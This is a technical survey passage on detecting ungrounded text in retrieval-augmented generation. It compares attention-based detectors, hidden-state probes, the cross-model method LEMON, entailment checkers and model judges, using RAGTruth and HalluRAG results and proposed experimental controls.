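A detector that passes these tests may still measure whether the generator used the passage, when the developer wants to know whether the passage supports the text. The table shows what the formulas lead one to expect in three cases where the two can be confused. These are predictions, not measurements:

| Case | Correct verdict | Lookback ratio | ReDeEP's external context score | LUMINA's context score | Observer probe |
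|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Answer recalled from memory that the passage also supports | Grounded | May flag it | Should accept it | May flag it | Should accept it |
| Passage read but misunderstood | Ungrounded | Likely to miss it | Likely to miss it | Likely to miss it | Can catch it if the observer reads correctly |
| Sound inference that copies nothing | Grounded | Should accept it | May flag it | Should accept it | Depends on the observer and its training examples |

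If a model recalls that the capital of Germany is Berlin, its attention heads may attend little to the passage, and replacing the passage may barely change its prediction. The lookback ratio and LUMINA's context score would then both be low, even though the passage supports the answer. ReDeEP's context score could still be high, because "Berlin" in the answer resembles "Berlin" in the passage whether the model copied the word or recalled it.

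Sun and colleagues come closest to testing this case with the "known" answers described earlier, whose average ReDeEP score was on the grounded side. But a model that can answer from memory may still use the passage, so some of these answers may not have come from memory. A direct test would use edited passages to identify answers that came from memory, keep those that the original passage supports, and count how many the detector flags.

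Models don't always cite the document they used, so checking citations is not enough. Wallat and colleagues describe *post-rationalisation*, in which a model answers from memory and then finds a document that appears to match. In their experiments, up to 57% of citations were of this kind.

In *Attributable Post-Rationalization in RAG Citations*, Khan and Bhuyan (2026) repeated this kind of experiment with an added control. Qwen2.5-7B answered questions from five passages and cited one passage per sentence. The researchers copied four consecutive words from a sentence of the answer into a passage the answer hadn't cited, then asked the question again. In one case, the model had correctly named Heath Ledger as the Joker in *The Dark Knight* and cited an article about him. After the researchers added "Heath Ledger plays the" to a summary of a Batman cartoon, the model gave the same answer but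 cited the summary, even though the article was still in the prompt.

The citation moved to the altered passage for 14.0% of sentences on Natural Questions, but only 2.9% on RAGTruth's questions. To find how much of this the added words cause, Khan and Bhuyan subtract the rate at which the model cites the same passage without them:

$$\text{effect} = P(\text{cites passage} \mid \text{words added}) - P(\text{cites passage} \mid \text{no words added})$$

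For passages that the answer hadn't cited, the second term is zero, because removing the added words restores the original prompt and the model repeats its original answer. In another version of the test, the researchers added the words to a passage that the answer already cited for a different sentence. The citation rate without the added words was 100%, because the researchers had selected only passages with a citation. With the added words, the model cited the passage in 79% to 90% of cases. The words therefore lowered the rate by 10 to 21 percentage points, so the high rate isn't evidence of post-rationalisation.

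Khan and Bhuyan also object that Wallat and colleagues reported rates without this control and counted only cases where the copied words reappeared in the new answer. In the new experiments, those words reappeared in 60% to 74% of answers even when the researchers added nothing. The 57% figure may therefore be too high, although the original experiment used a different, much larger model.

If the citation moves, the model chose it at least partly by matching words. This doesn't show that the answer came from memory, because the model could have read Ledger's name in the article and attached the citation afterwards. For the same reason, developers shouldn't use a model's citations as labels for which passage it used.

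**Misread passages.** The ultrasound answer looks like a misreading of the passage, and ReDeEP's context score could be high for it. The other two measures could also miss the error, because attention to the passage would be normal and an unrelated passage would probably lead to different numbers.

The best available evidence that this is common comes from Sun and colleagues, who found that the most-attended span was relevant in 77.5% of ungrounded cases, but this finding has the weaknesses described earlier. Attention weights also only partly determine what a head contributes, because the token vectors they multiply differ in length. A head can therefore attend mostly to the passage while most of what it adds comes from elsewhere. For example, a weight of 0.7 on a passage token with a vector of length 0.1 contributes a vector of length 0.07, while a weight of 0.3 on a token outside the passage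 with a vector of length 2 contributes one of length 0.6.

An overall AUROC on RAGTruth is a poor measure of how well a detector catches misreadings that contradict the source, because the dataset contains more additions than contradictions. A developer can use the dataset's tags to calculate recall for each type.

Suppose a passage gives a shop's hours as 9 am to 5 pm, Monday to Friday, and the response is that the shop is open 40 hours a week. The passage supports this inference, but "40" appears nowhere in it. The model has to attend to the opening hours, so the lookback ratio should be normal. ReDeEP is more likely to raise a false alarm, because the new number may not resemble the tokens it came from and the feed-forward layers may change the prediction a lot to compute it. LUMINA's context score should rise when the passage is replaced, unless the model's embeddings of different numbers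 are similar.

There is little evidence on how often detectors flag grounded inferences as ungrounded. RAGTruth's annotators marked only unsupported text, so its labels don't separate supported inferences from copied statements. To measure the problem, someone would need to tag a sample of grounded sentences as inferred or copied and compare the detector's false-alarm rates on the two groups.

### Changing the passage but not the response

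The most informative control pairs each response with two passages, one that supports it and one that doesn't. The length, style and generator are identical for both labels, so a detector that reads only the response will have an AUROC of exactly 0.5. Unrelated passages make the test too easy, because a detector could succeed by noticing that the topics differ. Changing one relevant fact in the supporting passage, as Xiong and colleagues did with the year in their medal example, gives a harder test.

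This control suits observer probes and text checkers best. It is less suitable for detectors that use the generator's internal states, because the generator might not have written the old response if it had been given the altered passage.

Rathmayr and colleagues acknowledge that they have not isolated features other than length that correlate with grounding. Training the same probe on responses without their passages would show how much of its performance comes from the response alone.

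### Controls to run before trusting an AUROC

- Keep all responses to the same passage on one side of the split between training and test data, and check a sample of the labels.
- Report answerable prompts separately, with and without refusals.
- Compare the detector with simple baselines: response length, a search for refusal phrases, and the error rates of each generator and task.
- Recalculate the AUROC using only pairs with the same generator, task and approximate length. For spans, match their position in the response too.
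- Retrain the detector without the passage, then test the full version on fixed responses with one fact changed in the passage.
- Report recall separately for contradictions and additions, and false-alarm rates for recalled answers and inferences.
- For any test that edits the input, run the same measurement without the edit and report both results.

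## Testing on new tasks, datasets and models

Developers rarely run a detector on exactly the kind of data it was trained on. They add a task, retrieve from different documents, or replace the generator with a newer model. If only the task or dataset changes, the detector's inputs still come from the same model and mean the same thing. Replacing the model is a bigger problem because the inputs themselves can change. Llama-2-7B has 1,024 attention heads and Llama-2-13B has 1,600, so a detector trained on the smaller model with one weight per head can't run on the larger one without some way of converting its inputs. A model from another developer may differ even more.

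The results only partly follow the expected order of difficulty, in which a new task is the easiest change, followed by a new dataset, a larger model of the same family, and a model from a new family. This may be because datasets differ in how people label them as well as in their text.

### A new task

Chuang and colleagues trained detectors on Llama-2-7B's answers to questions and tested them on its news summaries, then did the reverse. The AUROCs were:

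| Training and test task | Spans | Lookback Lens | Hidden state, layer 24 | Hidden state, layer 28 | Hidden state, layer 32 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Questions to summaries | Predefined | 0.853 | 0.813 | 0.836 | 0.794 |
| Summaries to questions | Predefined | 0.820 | 0.830 | 0.847 | 0.818 |
| Questions to summaries | Eight-token windows | 0.661 | 0.583 | 0.577 | 0.561 |
| Summaries to questions | Eight-token windows | 0.660 | 0.583 | 0.588 | 0.594 |

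On predefined spans, Lookback Lens does not consistently outperform hidden-state classifiers on a new task, although the Lookback Lens paper concludes that it does. It does better than the hidden-state classifiers in one transfer direction, but worse than two of the three in the other. Averaged over both directions, Lookback Lens and the layer-28 classifier each score about 0.84.

The effect of changing the training task is clearer when the test task stays the same. On summaries, Lookback Lens scores 0.888 after training on summaries and 0.853 after training on question answering, a loss of 0.035. The layer-28 classifier loses nothing (0.833 and 0.836). On question answering, Lookback Lens loses 0.092 and the layer-28 classifier loses 0.067. These losses are approximate because the within-task detectors trained on only half the data at a time, but they are not evidence that lookback ratios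 generalise better on clean spans.

On windows, however, Lookback Lens leads the layer 28 hidden-state classifier by 0.07 to 0.08 in both directions. A detector that runs while the model is writing has to use something like windows. Giving the hidden-state classifier four layers joined together, 16,384 numbers in all, doesn't close the gap. It scored 0.588 and 0.592.

The hidden-state classifiers might perform better with better training. They had AUROCs of 0.97 or more on their training windows, and a tuned penalty on large weights, which helped the full-size observer probes, could reduce such memorising. The advantage of lookback ratios on windows has therefore been shown only against hidden-state classifiers trained without a tuned penalty.

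Lookback Lens's window scores are about 0.2 lower on a new task, but the leak described earlier probably inflated the within-task scores. The drop is closer to 0.05 when measured from the score of about 0.71 that Frasca and colleagues found after splitting the data by response, although they scored single tokens instead of windows.

### A new dataset

Ridder and Schilling trained classifiers on hidden states and feed-forward activations from HalluRAG and tested them on RAGTruth, then swapped the datasets. The model stayed the same. The accuracies below are averages over ten training runs:

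| Input to the classifier | Trained and tested on HalluRAG | RAGTruth to HalluRAG | HalluRAG to RAGTruth |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-2-7B, hidden state, middle layer | 65.4% | 52.8% | 51.0% |
| Llama-2-7B, hidden state, last layer | 60.4% | 50.2% | 49.6% |
| Llama-2-7B, feed-forward, middle layer | 66.0% | 54.6% | 52.7% |
| Llama-2-7B, feed-forward, last layer | 64.9% | 51.2% | 49.7% |
| Mistral-7B, hidden state, middle layer | 67.5% | 62.3% | 56.6% |
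| Mistral-7B, hidden state, last layer | 73.3% | 58.5% | 57.1% |
| Mistral-7B, feed-forward, middle layer | 70.0% | 64.0% | 55.1% |
| Mistral-7B, feed-forward, last layer | 74.9% | 58.7% | 55.9% |

The classifiers for Llama-2-7B perform close to chance, while those for Mistral-7B keep some of their accuracy. For Mistral-7B, training on RAGTruth instead of HalluRAG lowers accuracy on HalluRAG by 5 to 6 percentage points for the middle-layer classifiers and 15 to 16 for the last-layer ones. The last layer had performed better when training and test data both came from HalluRAG, so much of its lead must have come from something specific to that dataset.

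Ridder and Schilling suspect overfitting, which is likely because HalluRAG has only 1,080 prompts for each version of a model. They recommend training on more varied prompts, but when they left out one prompt template or one passage length during training and tested on everything, they saw no significant change. That test is not very sensitive, because each template makes up only a third of the test set. If accuracy on the missing template fell from 65% to 50%, overall accuracy would fall by only 5 points.

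Different labeling rules could explain the failure equally well. Only HalluRAG has a rule for refusals, and only RAGTruth has one for null fields. A classifier that learned one dataset's rules perfectly could still mislabel many examples from the other.

When Matys and colleagues changed the dataset but kept the task and labelling method, their layer-28 classifier still had an AUROC of about 0.7, so a classifier trained on Llama-2-7B hidden states can transfer between datasets to some degree. Researchers could measure how much of the HalluRAG performance drop comes from labelling by relabelling a sample of both datasets under one rule, or by repeating the test on answerable prompts with the refusals removed.

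Accuracy also depends on the threshold, so part of the loss may come from a badly placed one, as it did for SAPLMA. A new threshold would easily fix that, whereas a classifier that no longer ranks examples correctly would need new training data. Anyone repeating the experiment should report AUROCs to distinguish the two problems.

### A larger model in the same family

To use a detector trained on Llama-2-7B with Llama-2-13B, Chuang and colleagues fitted a linear regression that predicts the smaller model's lookback ratios from the larger model's. Both models process the same text. For each example, this gives a list $r_{13}$ of 1,600 ratios and a list $r_7$ of 1,024, and the regression finds the matrix $M$ and constants $c$ that make

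$$r_7 \approx M r_{13} + c$$

as accurate as possible over the training examples. The 7B detector then scores the predicted ratios as if they came from its own model:

$$P(\text{grounded}) = \sigma\big(w \cdot (M r_{13} + c) + b\big) = \sigma\big((M^{\top} w) \cdot r_{13} + w \cdot c + b\big)$$

The right-hand side is an ordinary Lookback Lens for the 13B model, with one weight per head, except that the weights are obtained using $M$. Fitting $M$ requires no labels for the larger model, only text that both models can process.

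The matrix has about 1.6 million entries, and the regression has no penalty to keep them small. If each response counts as one example, there are fewer examples (1,000 summaries) than inputs (1,600), so many matrices fit the training data perfectly, and most of them would predict new text badly. A penalised regression would be an easy improvement to try.

The AUROCs on the 13B model were:

| Training and test data | Spans | Detector trained on 13B | Detector transferred from 7B |
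|---|---|---|---|
| Questions to summaries | Predefined | 0.840 | 0.735 |
| Summaries to questions | Predefined | 0.843 | 0.782 |
| Questions to other questions | Predefined | 0.933 | 0.806 |
| Questions to summaries | Windows | 0.604 | 0.588 |
| Summaries to questions | Windows | 0.608 | 0.605 |
| Questions to other questions | Windows | 0.637 | 0.624 |

On predefined spans, the transferred detector scores 0.06 to 0.13 lower than the detector trained on the 13B model. The largest drop is on question answering, from 0.933 to 0.806. On windows, the two detectors score almost the same, but even the one trained on the 13B model scores low there.

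The "other questions" rows also help settle the earlier doubt about leaks. For these rows, the researchers trained on 2,499 examples from a separate part of Natural Questions, so no response could appear in both the training and test sets. The score on predefined spans stayed high, at 0.933, but the window score was 0.637, compared with 0.871 in the original two-fold test on the 7B model. The change of model and document source may account for part of that difference, but we would expect the same pattern if the leak had inflated the window scores and left the predefined-span scores mostly unaffected.

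Both detectors classified text from the 7B model. Chuang and colleagues ran the 13B model over the smaller model's responses so that the two sets of ratios would describe the same words. The table therefore doesn't show how well either detector finds errors in the 13B model's own responses. Chuang and colleagues' objection to reading attention weights on another model's text applies here too.

### Why heads don't correspond across families

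The order of the heads within a layer is arbitrary. Each head multiplies its attention weights $A_h$ by its value vectors $V_h$ and its own block $W_h$ of the output matrix, and the layer adds up the results:

$$\text{attention output} = \sum_{h=1}^{H} A_h V_h W_h$$

An attention layer sums the contributions of its heads, so exchanging heads 5 and 13, along with their weights, gives a model that writes exactly the same text. With 32 heads, each layer has about 2.6 × 10³⁵ possible orders. Models in which several heads share key and value weights allow fewer, but the same reasoning applies. Because training starts from random weights, there is no reason to expect two separately trained models to have their heads in the same order.

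The correlation of 0.04 between the lookback ratios of Llama-2-7B and Mistral-7B, mentioned earlier, comes from a single word. RAGTruth includes a record for The Lark, a restaurant that is closed on Mondays. Both models wrote that it is open Monday to Sunday, and Bar-Shalom and colleagues compared the ratios at "Sunday". They then compared the ratios at all 104 ungrounded words that the two models shared. The average correlation was 0.07 and the highest was 0.19.

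Low correlations may mean that the models contain the same kinds of heads in different places, in which case sorting the heads would solve the problem, or that they contain different kinds of heads, which no sorting could match.

The researchers tried aligning attention heads between two models. Their method pairs layers by relative depth, so layer 16 of a 32-layer model goes with layer 20 of a 40-layer model. Within each pair of layers, it matches heads by their average lookback ratio, choosing the pairing with the smallest total difference. For example, if two heads average 0.9 and 0.2 in one model and 0.25 and 0.8 in the other, keeping the order gives a total difference of 1.25 and swapping gives 0.15, so the method swaps them.

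Similar average lookback ratios are weak evidence that two heads do the same job. For the new model, the averages come from one unlabelled response, and a lookback ratio changes with response length even when the head behaves the same way. The method also discards heads because it uses the training model with the fewest heads per layer as its reference. This is usually Qwen2.5-3B, which has 16, so the method leaves out 24 of the 40 heads in each layer of Llama-2-13B. A poor result therefore wouldn't prove that the models have different kinds of heads.

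### LEMON

LEMON, which Bar-Shalom and colleagues released in October 2026, avoids matching heads at all. It builds on CHARM, the graph network described earlier, and computes the same score whatever order the heads come in. The steps are:

1. Drop every attention weight below 0.1. Merge all the prompt tokens into one node, and merge the response into nodes of eight tokens each.
2. Give each node its attention to itself, separately for every layer and head, together with the average probability that the model assigned to its tokens. Attach the attention weights between nodes to the connections, again separately for every layer and head.
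3. Update each node with information from the prompt and from earlier parts of the response. Every head goes through the same small network.
4. Pass information along the sequence of response nodes with a small transformer, one head at a time.
5. Average the results over all layers and heads, and turn the average into a score.

If $h_n^{l,k}$ is the vector for node $n$ at head $k$ of layer $l$, the last step is

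$$\text{score}_n = \text{network}\Big(\frac{1}{LH}\sum_{l=1}^{L}\sum_{k=1}^{H} h_n^{l,k}\Big)$$

If one model has two heads with ratios of 0.9 and 0.2, and a second model has the same heads in the opposite order, a linear classifier with weights of 1 and −1 gives 0.7 for the first model and −0.7 for the second. If the shared network squared each ratio, the average would be 0.425 for both models. The method can still distinguish sets of heads with the same mean ratio. Two heads at 0.55 have the same mean as heads at 0.9 and 0.2, but their average square is 0.30 instead of 0.425.

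A second version of LEMON lets heads and layers exchange information before the average. It treats the order of layers as a cycle. The researchers describe this as a modelling choice, since reordering layers, unlike reordering heads, changes the output.

LEMON loses some information at the start. A head that spreads its attention evenly over a 400-token passage gives each token at most 0.0025, far below the cut-off, so LEMON discards this attention. Because LEMON merges the prompt, it also counts attention to the passage, the question and any attention sink together. The transformer receives each node's position in the response, so the network could learn where errors tend to occur.

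### Results on held-out models

Bar-Shalom and colleagues used six models from 2023 and 2024. They trained on five, tested on the sixth without any labels from it, and repeated this for each model. The detectors scored eight-token windows on RAGTruth's three tasks, and the table gives the average AUROC over those tasks for the better version of LEMON, the one that keeps heads separate until the end:

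| Held-out model | Token probability | Lookback Lens | Lookback Lens, aligned | Hidden state, layer 24 | CHARM | LEMON |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-2-7B | 0.578 | 0.488 | 0.613 | 0.529 | 0.455 | 0.749 |
| Llama-2-13B | 0.523 | 0.539 | 0.542 | 0.525 | 0.573 | 0.755 |
| Mistral-7B | 0.676 | 0.495 | 0.575 | 0.510 | 0.422 | 0.685 |
| Mistral-Nemo-12B | 0.583 | 0.524 | 0.606 | 0.503 | 0.442 | 0.648 |
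| Qwen2.5-3B | 0.616 | 0.543 | 0.501 | 0.493 | 0.419 | 0.662 |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 0.611 | 0.500 | 0.587 | 0.522 | 0.578 | 0.663 |
| Average | 0.598 | 0.515 | 0.571 | 0.514 | 0.481 | 0.694 |

LEMON has the highest average for every model. The other version averages 0.678. LEMON does best on question answering, averaging about 0.76, compared with 0.66 on both summaries and business overviews.

Lookback Lens and the hidden-state probe score near chance, which the set-up almost guarantees because both treat the same position in two models as the same feature. This makes even less sense for hidden states than for attention heads, because the 100th number in Llama-2-7B's vector has no relation to the 100th number in Qwen2.5-7B's. Layer 24 is also close to the end of a 28-layer model but just past the middle of a 40-layer one. CHARM does worse than guessing for some models, with an AUROC of 0.328 on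 Mistral-7B's answers to questions. These scores show that developers can't move such detectors between models unchanged, but a new method could easily beat them.

Token probability, which needs no training, is a stronger baseline. On Mistral-7B it nearly equals LEMON overall and does better on summaries (0.711 against 0.641) and business overviews (0.648 against 0.608). LEMON also uses token probabilities. In an ablation, a small transformer trained on those probabilities alone averaged 0.645, while LEMON without them averaged 0.656. A developer who wants the simplest detector for a new model could therefore get about half of LEMON's gain over raw token probability without extracting attention weights.

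The attention-based part depends on ignoring head order. Replacing that part with ordinary networks that assign a fixed role to each position lowered the average from 0.678 in the second version to 0.587.

### Related models and machine labels

The test uses two Llama-2, two Mistral and two Qwen2.5 models, so when one is held out, the training data still includes another model from the same family. Holding out Llama-2-7B, for example, leaves Llama-2-13B, which the same developer trained with the same recipe. The results in the table therefore don't measure transfer to a new family.

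In a harder test in the same paper, Bar-Shalom and colleagues trained LEMON on one model and tested it on the other five, four of which belong to different families. The average AUROC was 0.669, compared with 0.598 for token probability. LEMON's average varied somewhat with the training model, from 0.690 with Qwen2.5-3B to 0.643 with Llama-2-7B, though the set of test models also changed.

They also applied the trained detectors to ten further models from 2023 to 2025, including Pythia, Phi-4-mini and the very small SmolLM2 models, and got an average of 0.677, against 0.538 for token probability. The questions come from Mu-SHROOM and PsiloQA, two datasets in which models answer from memory, so an unsupported claim means a false one. This is evidence that the detectors transfer to new model families, but not that they do so in RAG. If LEMON's score works about as well when there is no passage,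 it can't depend only on how the model attends to a passage, and the network may have learned more general signs that a model is unsure.

The other weakness is the labels. RAGTruth has human labels for Llama-2-7B, Llama-2-13B and Mistral-7B, but for the other three models, the researchers generated new responses and used Qwen2.5-32B to mark the unsupported spans. They checked 90 of these responses and concluded that the labels are accurate enough for training and that most of the errors are false alarms.

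The judge seems to have raised many false alarms. It marked at least one span in 28 of 30 answers to questions and in all 30 business overviews. Human annotators had found errors in 29% of answers and 69% of overviews, though those came from the 2023 models. The judge flagged "Cheese (optional)" in a recipe although the passage lists cheese, and a restaurant's location in Santa Barbara although the record gives the city. It marked fewer summaries, leaving 17 of 30 unmarked.

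The test scores depend on the same kind of label. LEMON's AUROC averages 0.730 on the three models with human labels, 0.137 above token probability. On the three with machine labels, it averages 0.658, only 0.054 above token probability. Wrong labels lower any detector's measured AUROC, so LEMON may be better on these models than it appears. But the models with machine labels are also newer, and their errors may be harder to detect. Human labels for a few hundred of their responses would help separate the two explanations.

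### A few labels from the new model

A developer who can label some responses from the new model doesn't have to rely on transfer. Bar-Shalom and colleagues tested how many labels this takes. They retrained LEMON with a second output for each training model and gave the two outputs equal weight in training. Unlike the original output, the second takes account of which head is which. For a new model, they kept the network fixed, extracted one number per head, and fitted a logistic regression to the labelled examples. Adding the second output didn't make the original score worse.

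With ten labelled examples, adapting LEMON to the new model beat a Lookback Lens fitted to the same ten by 0.022. With more examples, the two performed about equally well, so a developer with more than a handful of labels could fit an ordinary Lookback Lens instead, which is much simpler.

Machine labels are cheap enough that developers can realistically label new data, and Chuang and colleagues consider 1,000 labelled examples feasible. Transfer without new labels matters more to developers who need human annotators or who change generators so often that relabelling becomes a burden.

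An observer probe is another option, since holding out one RAGTruth generator lowered its AUROC by at most about 0.02. That test scored whole responses, so its AUROCs aren't comparable with LEMON's.

### Larger models, longer texts and other languages

The models in these transfer tests have at most 13 billion parameters, and none was trained to reason at length before answering. Such reasoning could cause errors in an attention-based detector even if the heads behave as before. In the earlier example, a head that splits its attention 0.6 to 0.4 between a 400-token passage and the generated text has a lookback ratio of 0.07 after 20 tokens. If 2,000 tokens of reasoning come before the same 20-token answer, the ratio rises to 0.88. A detector trained on short answers would mistake this for close attention to the passage. Counting only the tokens of the final answer would avoid the increase,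 but would ignore any attention to a mistake in the reasoning.

A mixture-of-experts model has many feed-forward networks in each layer and sends each token to a few of them. Its attention weights have the same form as in other models, so the lookback ratio applies without changes. ReDeEP's parametric knowledge score is harder to interpret because it may change when the model selects different networks or when one network adds more to the hidden state. One such model, Llama 4 Scout, did well as a scoring model for LUMINA, which doesn't measure the feed-forward layers individually.

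All the transfer results above are for English. Mu-SHROOM and PsiloQA cover several languages, but Bar-Shalom and colleagues used only the English parts. The datasets mostly cover news, encyclopedia articles, everyday questions and local businesses. Contracts or medical records would therefore count as a new dataset, and a developer working with them should expect performance losses at least as uncertain as those between HalluRAG and RAGTruth.

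The passages are also short, with under 4,000 characters of retrieved text in HalluRAG's longest prompts. The observer set-up that Rathmayr and colleagues describe truncates inputs from the right at 4,096 tokens, and the response comes last. A 5,000-token passage would therefore push out the entire response, leaving the probe nothing to score. A developer with long documents has to raise the limit or shorten the passage, then check the probe again on labelled examples of that length.

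## Comparing with entailment checkers and model judges

Whether a passage supports a response depends only on those two texts, so a good enough checker can judge support without the generator's attention patterns or hidden states. If a text-only checker works as well as a detector that reads these internals, developers need another reason to extract them, such as lower compute use or the ability to act while the model is still writing.

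### How the outside methods work

An *entailment checker* reads a passage and a claim, and scores how well the passage supports the claim. Common ones include AlignScore, MiniCheck and Vectara's HHEM. *MiniCheck* (2024) describes a checker with 770 million parameters. Synthetic examples with realistic errors generated by GPT-4 trained it to check each fact in a claim and to recognise claims that combine information from several sentences. It matched GPT-4's accuracy at 400 times lower cost on LLM-AggreFact, a benchmark that the paper assembled from earlier fact-checking datasets.

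These checkers take a claim as input, so developers usually split a response into sentences first. For example, a checker might give a support score of 0.95 to the ultrasound answer's 17-week advice and 0.10 to its claim about the best pictures. The lowest score correctly flags the response, but the average of 0.53 might not.

A *span detector* labels every token of the response. *LettuceDetect* (2025) fine-tunes ModernBERT, a text encoder, on RAGTruth's span labels. The model reads the passage, question and response together and predicts whether each response token is supported. The highest token score can serve as the score for the whole response. Like the observer probe, LettuceDetect classifies hidden states, but it uses its own hidden states. Its training also adjusts the entire encoder, while the observer probe fits only a linear classifier.

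A *model judge* is a language model that is asked whether the passage supports the response. The developer can use its answer or the probability it assigns to "Yes". RefChecker (2024) uses one model to extract claims from the response and another to check each claim against the documents. Developers can also fine-tune a judge. Niu and colleagues trained Llama-2-13B to list unsupported spans, and Lynx is an open judge from 2024.

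In 2026, several companies released *decision models*, which choose from a fixed list of verdicts and return a probability for each instead of writing text. They cost much less to run than large general-purpose judges.

### What a fair comparison requires

Two detectors' results are comparable only if the detectors were tested on the same responses, trained on the same labels, and given thresholds chosen in the same way.

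A poor detector can get a respectable F1 if its threshold is chosen on the test data. Yeh and colleagues report each method's F1 at the threshold that works best on that data. On Mistral-7B's RAGTruth responses, RefChecker gets an F1 of 0.716 this way, but its recall is 1 and its precision equals the base rate of 0.558, which means it flags every response.

In the LUMINA paper's results table, the AUROC of 0.857 is for Llama-2-13B scoring its own responses, but Rathmayr and colleagues attribute it to responses by GPT-4 and ChatGPT. This affects one of the most important comparisons, because they compare 0.857 with their combined detector's average of 0.865 on those two generators and claim no improvement. On Llama-2-13B's responses, their detector has an AUROC of 0.934, so they understate their lead.

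The two papers can be compared directly for three generators. The base rates in both match the same 450 test responses for each:

| Detector | Fitted to RAGTruth labels | Llama-2-7B | Llama-2-13B | Mistral-7B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| P(True) | No | 0.520 | 0.754 | 0.753 |
| RefChecker | No | 0.587 | 0.636 | 0.602 |
| LUMINA | No | 0.765 | 0.857 | 0.769 |
| LettuceDetect-large | Yes | 0.820 | 0.885 | 0.882 |
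| Observer probe, Qwen2.5-14B | Yes | 0.842 | 0.916 | 0.886 |
| LettuceDetect and probe, averaged | Yes | 0.875 | 0.934 | 0.931 |

LUMINA performs best of the three methods that need no labels. One of the others, P(True), prompts a model to judge whether an answer is true, not whether the passage supports it. The three detectors fitted to RAGTruth's labels score higher than LUMINA on every generator, and one of them, LettuceDetect, uses only text. The comparison therefore shows more clearly that labels help than that internal signals do.

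### Early comparisons

Chuang and colleagues compared Lookback Lens with two entailment checkers in 2024. One was Vectara's model, which had learned from about 731,000 annotated summarisation examples. The other was a smaller model, DeBERTa-v3-base, which they fine-tuned on the same examples as Lookback Lens. On predefined spans, the AUROCs were:

| Detector | Summaries | Question answering |
|---|---|---|
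| Lookback Lens, trained on the other task | 0.853 | 0.820 |
| DeBERTa, trained on the other task | 0.551 | 0.710 |
| Vectara's model | 0.766 | 0.586 |

These results favour attention weights, but the spans put the checkers at a disadvantage. A span may be only a few words, such as "20 and 32 weeks", which is not a claim that a passage could support or contradict. Lookback Lens can still use the surrounding text because the attention weights come from the full response. Its lead over Vectara's model on question answering shrinks from 0.234 on predefined spans to 0.042 on eight-token windows, but its lead on summaries stays about the same (0.087 and 0.090).

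In the same year, Wu, Gu and colleagues (2024), in *Synchronous Faithfulness Monitoring for Trustworthy Retrieval-Augmented Generation*, scored complete sentences, which suits entailment checkers better. Their detector, SynCheck, combines AlignScore with token probabilities, measures of uncertainty, and the change in the model's predictions when the passage is removed. The table averages their AUROCs over RAGTruth's three tasks:

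| Detector | Llama-2-7B | Mistral-7B |
|---|---|---|
| AlignScore | 0.740 | 0.812 |
| MiniCheck | 0.793 | 0.843 |
| GPT-4-Turbo, listing unsupported spans | 0.757 | 0.811 |
| Llama-2-13B, fine-tuned to list spans | 0.755 | 0.743 |
| SynCheck | 0.802 | 0.857 |

SynCheck has the highest averages, but MiniCheck's are within 0.009 and 0.014 of them, and MiniCheck doesn't use the generator's internals or any RAGTruth labels. AUROC probably understates how good the two judges that list spans are, because a sentence either contains a listed span or doesn't, so these judges can't rank sentences by degree.

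### The test on 2,700 responses

Rathmayr and colleagues ran outside checkers and observer probes on all 2,700 RAGTruth test responses in 2026. F1 uses a fixed threshold of 0.5:

| Detector | AUROC | F1 |
|---|---|---|
| MiniCheck | 0.663 | 0.577 |
| Prompted judge, Qwen2.5-3B | 0.661 | 0.239 |
| LettuceDetect-base | 0.840 | 0.751 |
| LettuceDetect-large | 0.864 | 0.792 |
| Observer probe, Qwen2.5-3B | 0.879 | 0.738 |
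| Observer probe, Qwen2.5-14B | 0.894 | 0.763 |
| LettuceDetect-large and 3B probe, averaged | 0.915 | 0.809 |
| LettuceDetect-large and 14B probe, averaged | 0.924 | 0.820 |

The probe ranks responses better than LettuceDetect-large but has a lower F1 at the default threshold. Its lead over MiniCheck and the prompted judge is much larger, but there are good reasons to doubt that either was a strong baseline.

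MiniCheck's AUROC is 0.490 to 0.605 on the individual tasks here, compared with 0.778 to 0.874 in the SynCheck paper. The most likely explanation is the length of the text being checked. Rathmayr and colleagues appear to have given MiniCheck each response as a single claim, whereas in the SynCheck paper it was given one sentence at a time. Scoring each sentence and keeping the lowest score would be a better test of MiniCheck on whole responses.

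The prompted judges are the same four models that serve as observers. Each received the passage, question and response and was asked whether any part of the response was unsupported. The score was the model's probability of answering "Yes". The AUROCs ranged from 0.418 to 0.728, each at least 0.166 below that of the probe on the same model. Rathmayr and colleagues conclude that the hidden state contains information missing from the model's verdict.

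But the probe was trained on 15,090 labelled responses, while each judge had no examples and the same prompt, which was not tuned for any model. The researchers acknowledge that the untuned prompt could explain why Llama-3.1-8B scored worse than guessing, and they treat all the judges' scores as lower bounds. The 3B judge's F1 was 0.239, apparently because it almost never answered "Yes".

Another of their experiments suggests that the labels account for much of the gap. The probes described earlier that were trained on answer correctness, without passages, had AUROCs of 0.642 to 0.723 on the same test. The prompted judges scored 0.661 to 0.728 for the Qwen models. Without support labels, probing the hidden states was therefore no better than prompting the model. Fine-tuning the judges on the same 15,090 responses would give a fairer comparison.

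Training on RAGTruth's labels also gives the probe and LettuceDetect an advantage over any checker that hasn't learned its annotation rules. When Rathmayr and colleagues applied the RAGTruth probes to HaluEval without retraining, the AUROCs were 0.837 to 0.943 for question answering, 0.682 to 0.804 for dialogue and 0.643 to 0.704 for summaries, compared with 0.770 to 0.838 for RAGTruth summaries. On data that differ from RAGTruth, the probe may not still outperform a general-purpose judge.

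### Stronger judges

The largest judge in that test has 14 billion parameters and dates from 2024. Liu, Xue and colleagues (2026), in *Decision Models as Judges for Hallucination Detection*, tested much newer models on 2,675 RAGTruth responses. They compared five decision models with gpt-6-sol, a general-purpose model from OpenAI. The main measure was balanced accuracy, the average of the share of ungrounded responses flagged and the share of grounded responses accepted:

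| Judge | Balanced accuracy |
|---|---|
| pplx (Perplexity Decider) | 82.7% |
| gpt-6-sol | 82.7% |
| jev | 82.5% |
| d1 | 75.8% |
| clef | 68.2% |
| gpt-6-luna | 64.0% |

The top three are effectively tied, but they make different mistakes. Pplx misses 31.5% of ungrounded responses and wrongly flags 3.2% of grounded ones, while gpt-6-sol misses 5.9% and wrongly flags 28.8%. If these rates held for a generator that gave ungrounded responses 10% of the time, about 70% of pplx's flags would be correct, compared with 27% of gpt-6-sol's.

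These results can be compared with the observer probe's, because the 2,675 responses include the same number of ungrounded responses as the full test set, 943, and only 25 fewer grounded ones. For gpt-6-sol, the error rates imply about 887 correct flags, 56 misses and 499 false alarms:

$$F_1 = \frac{2 \times 887}{2 \times 887 + 56 + 499} = 0.76$$

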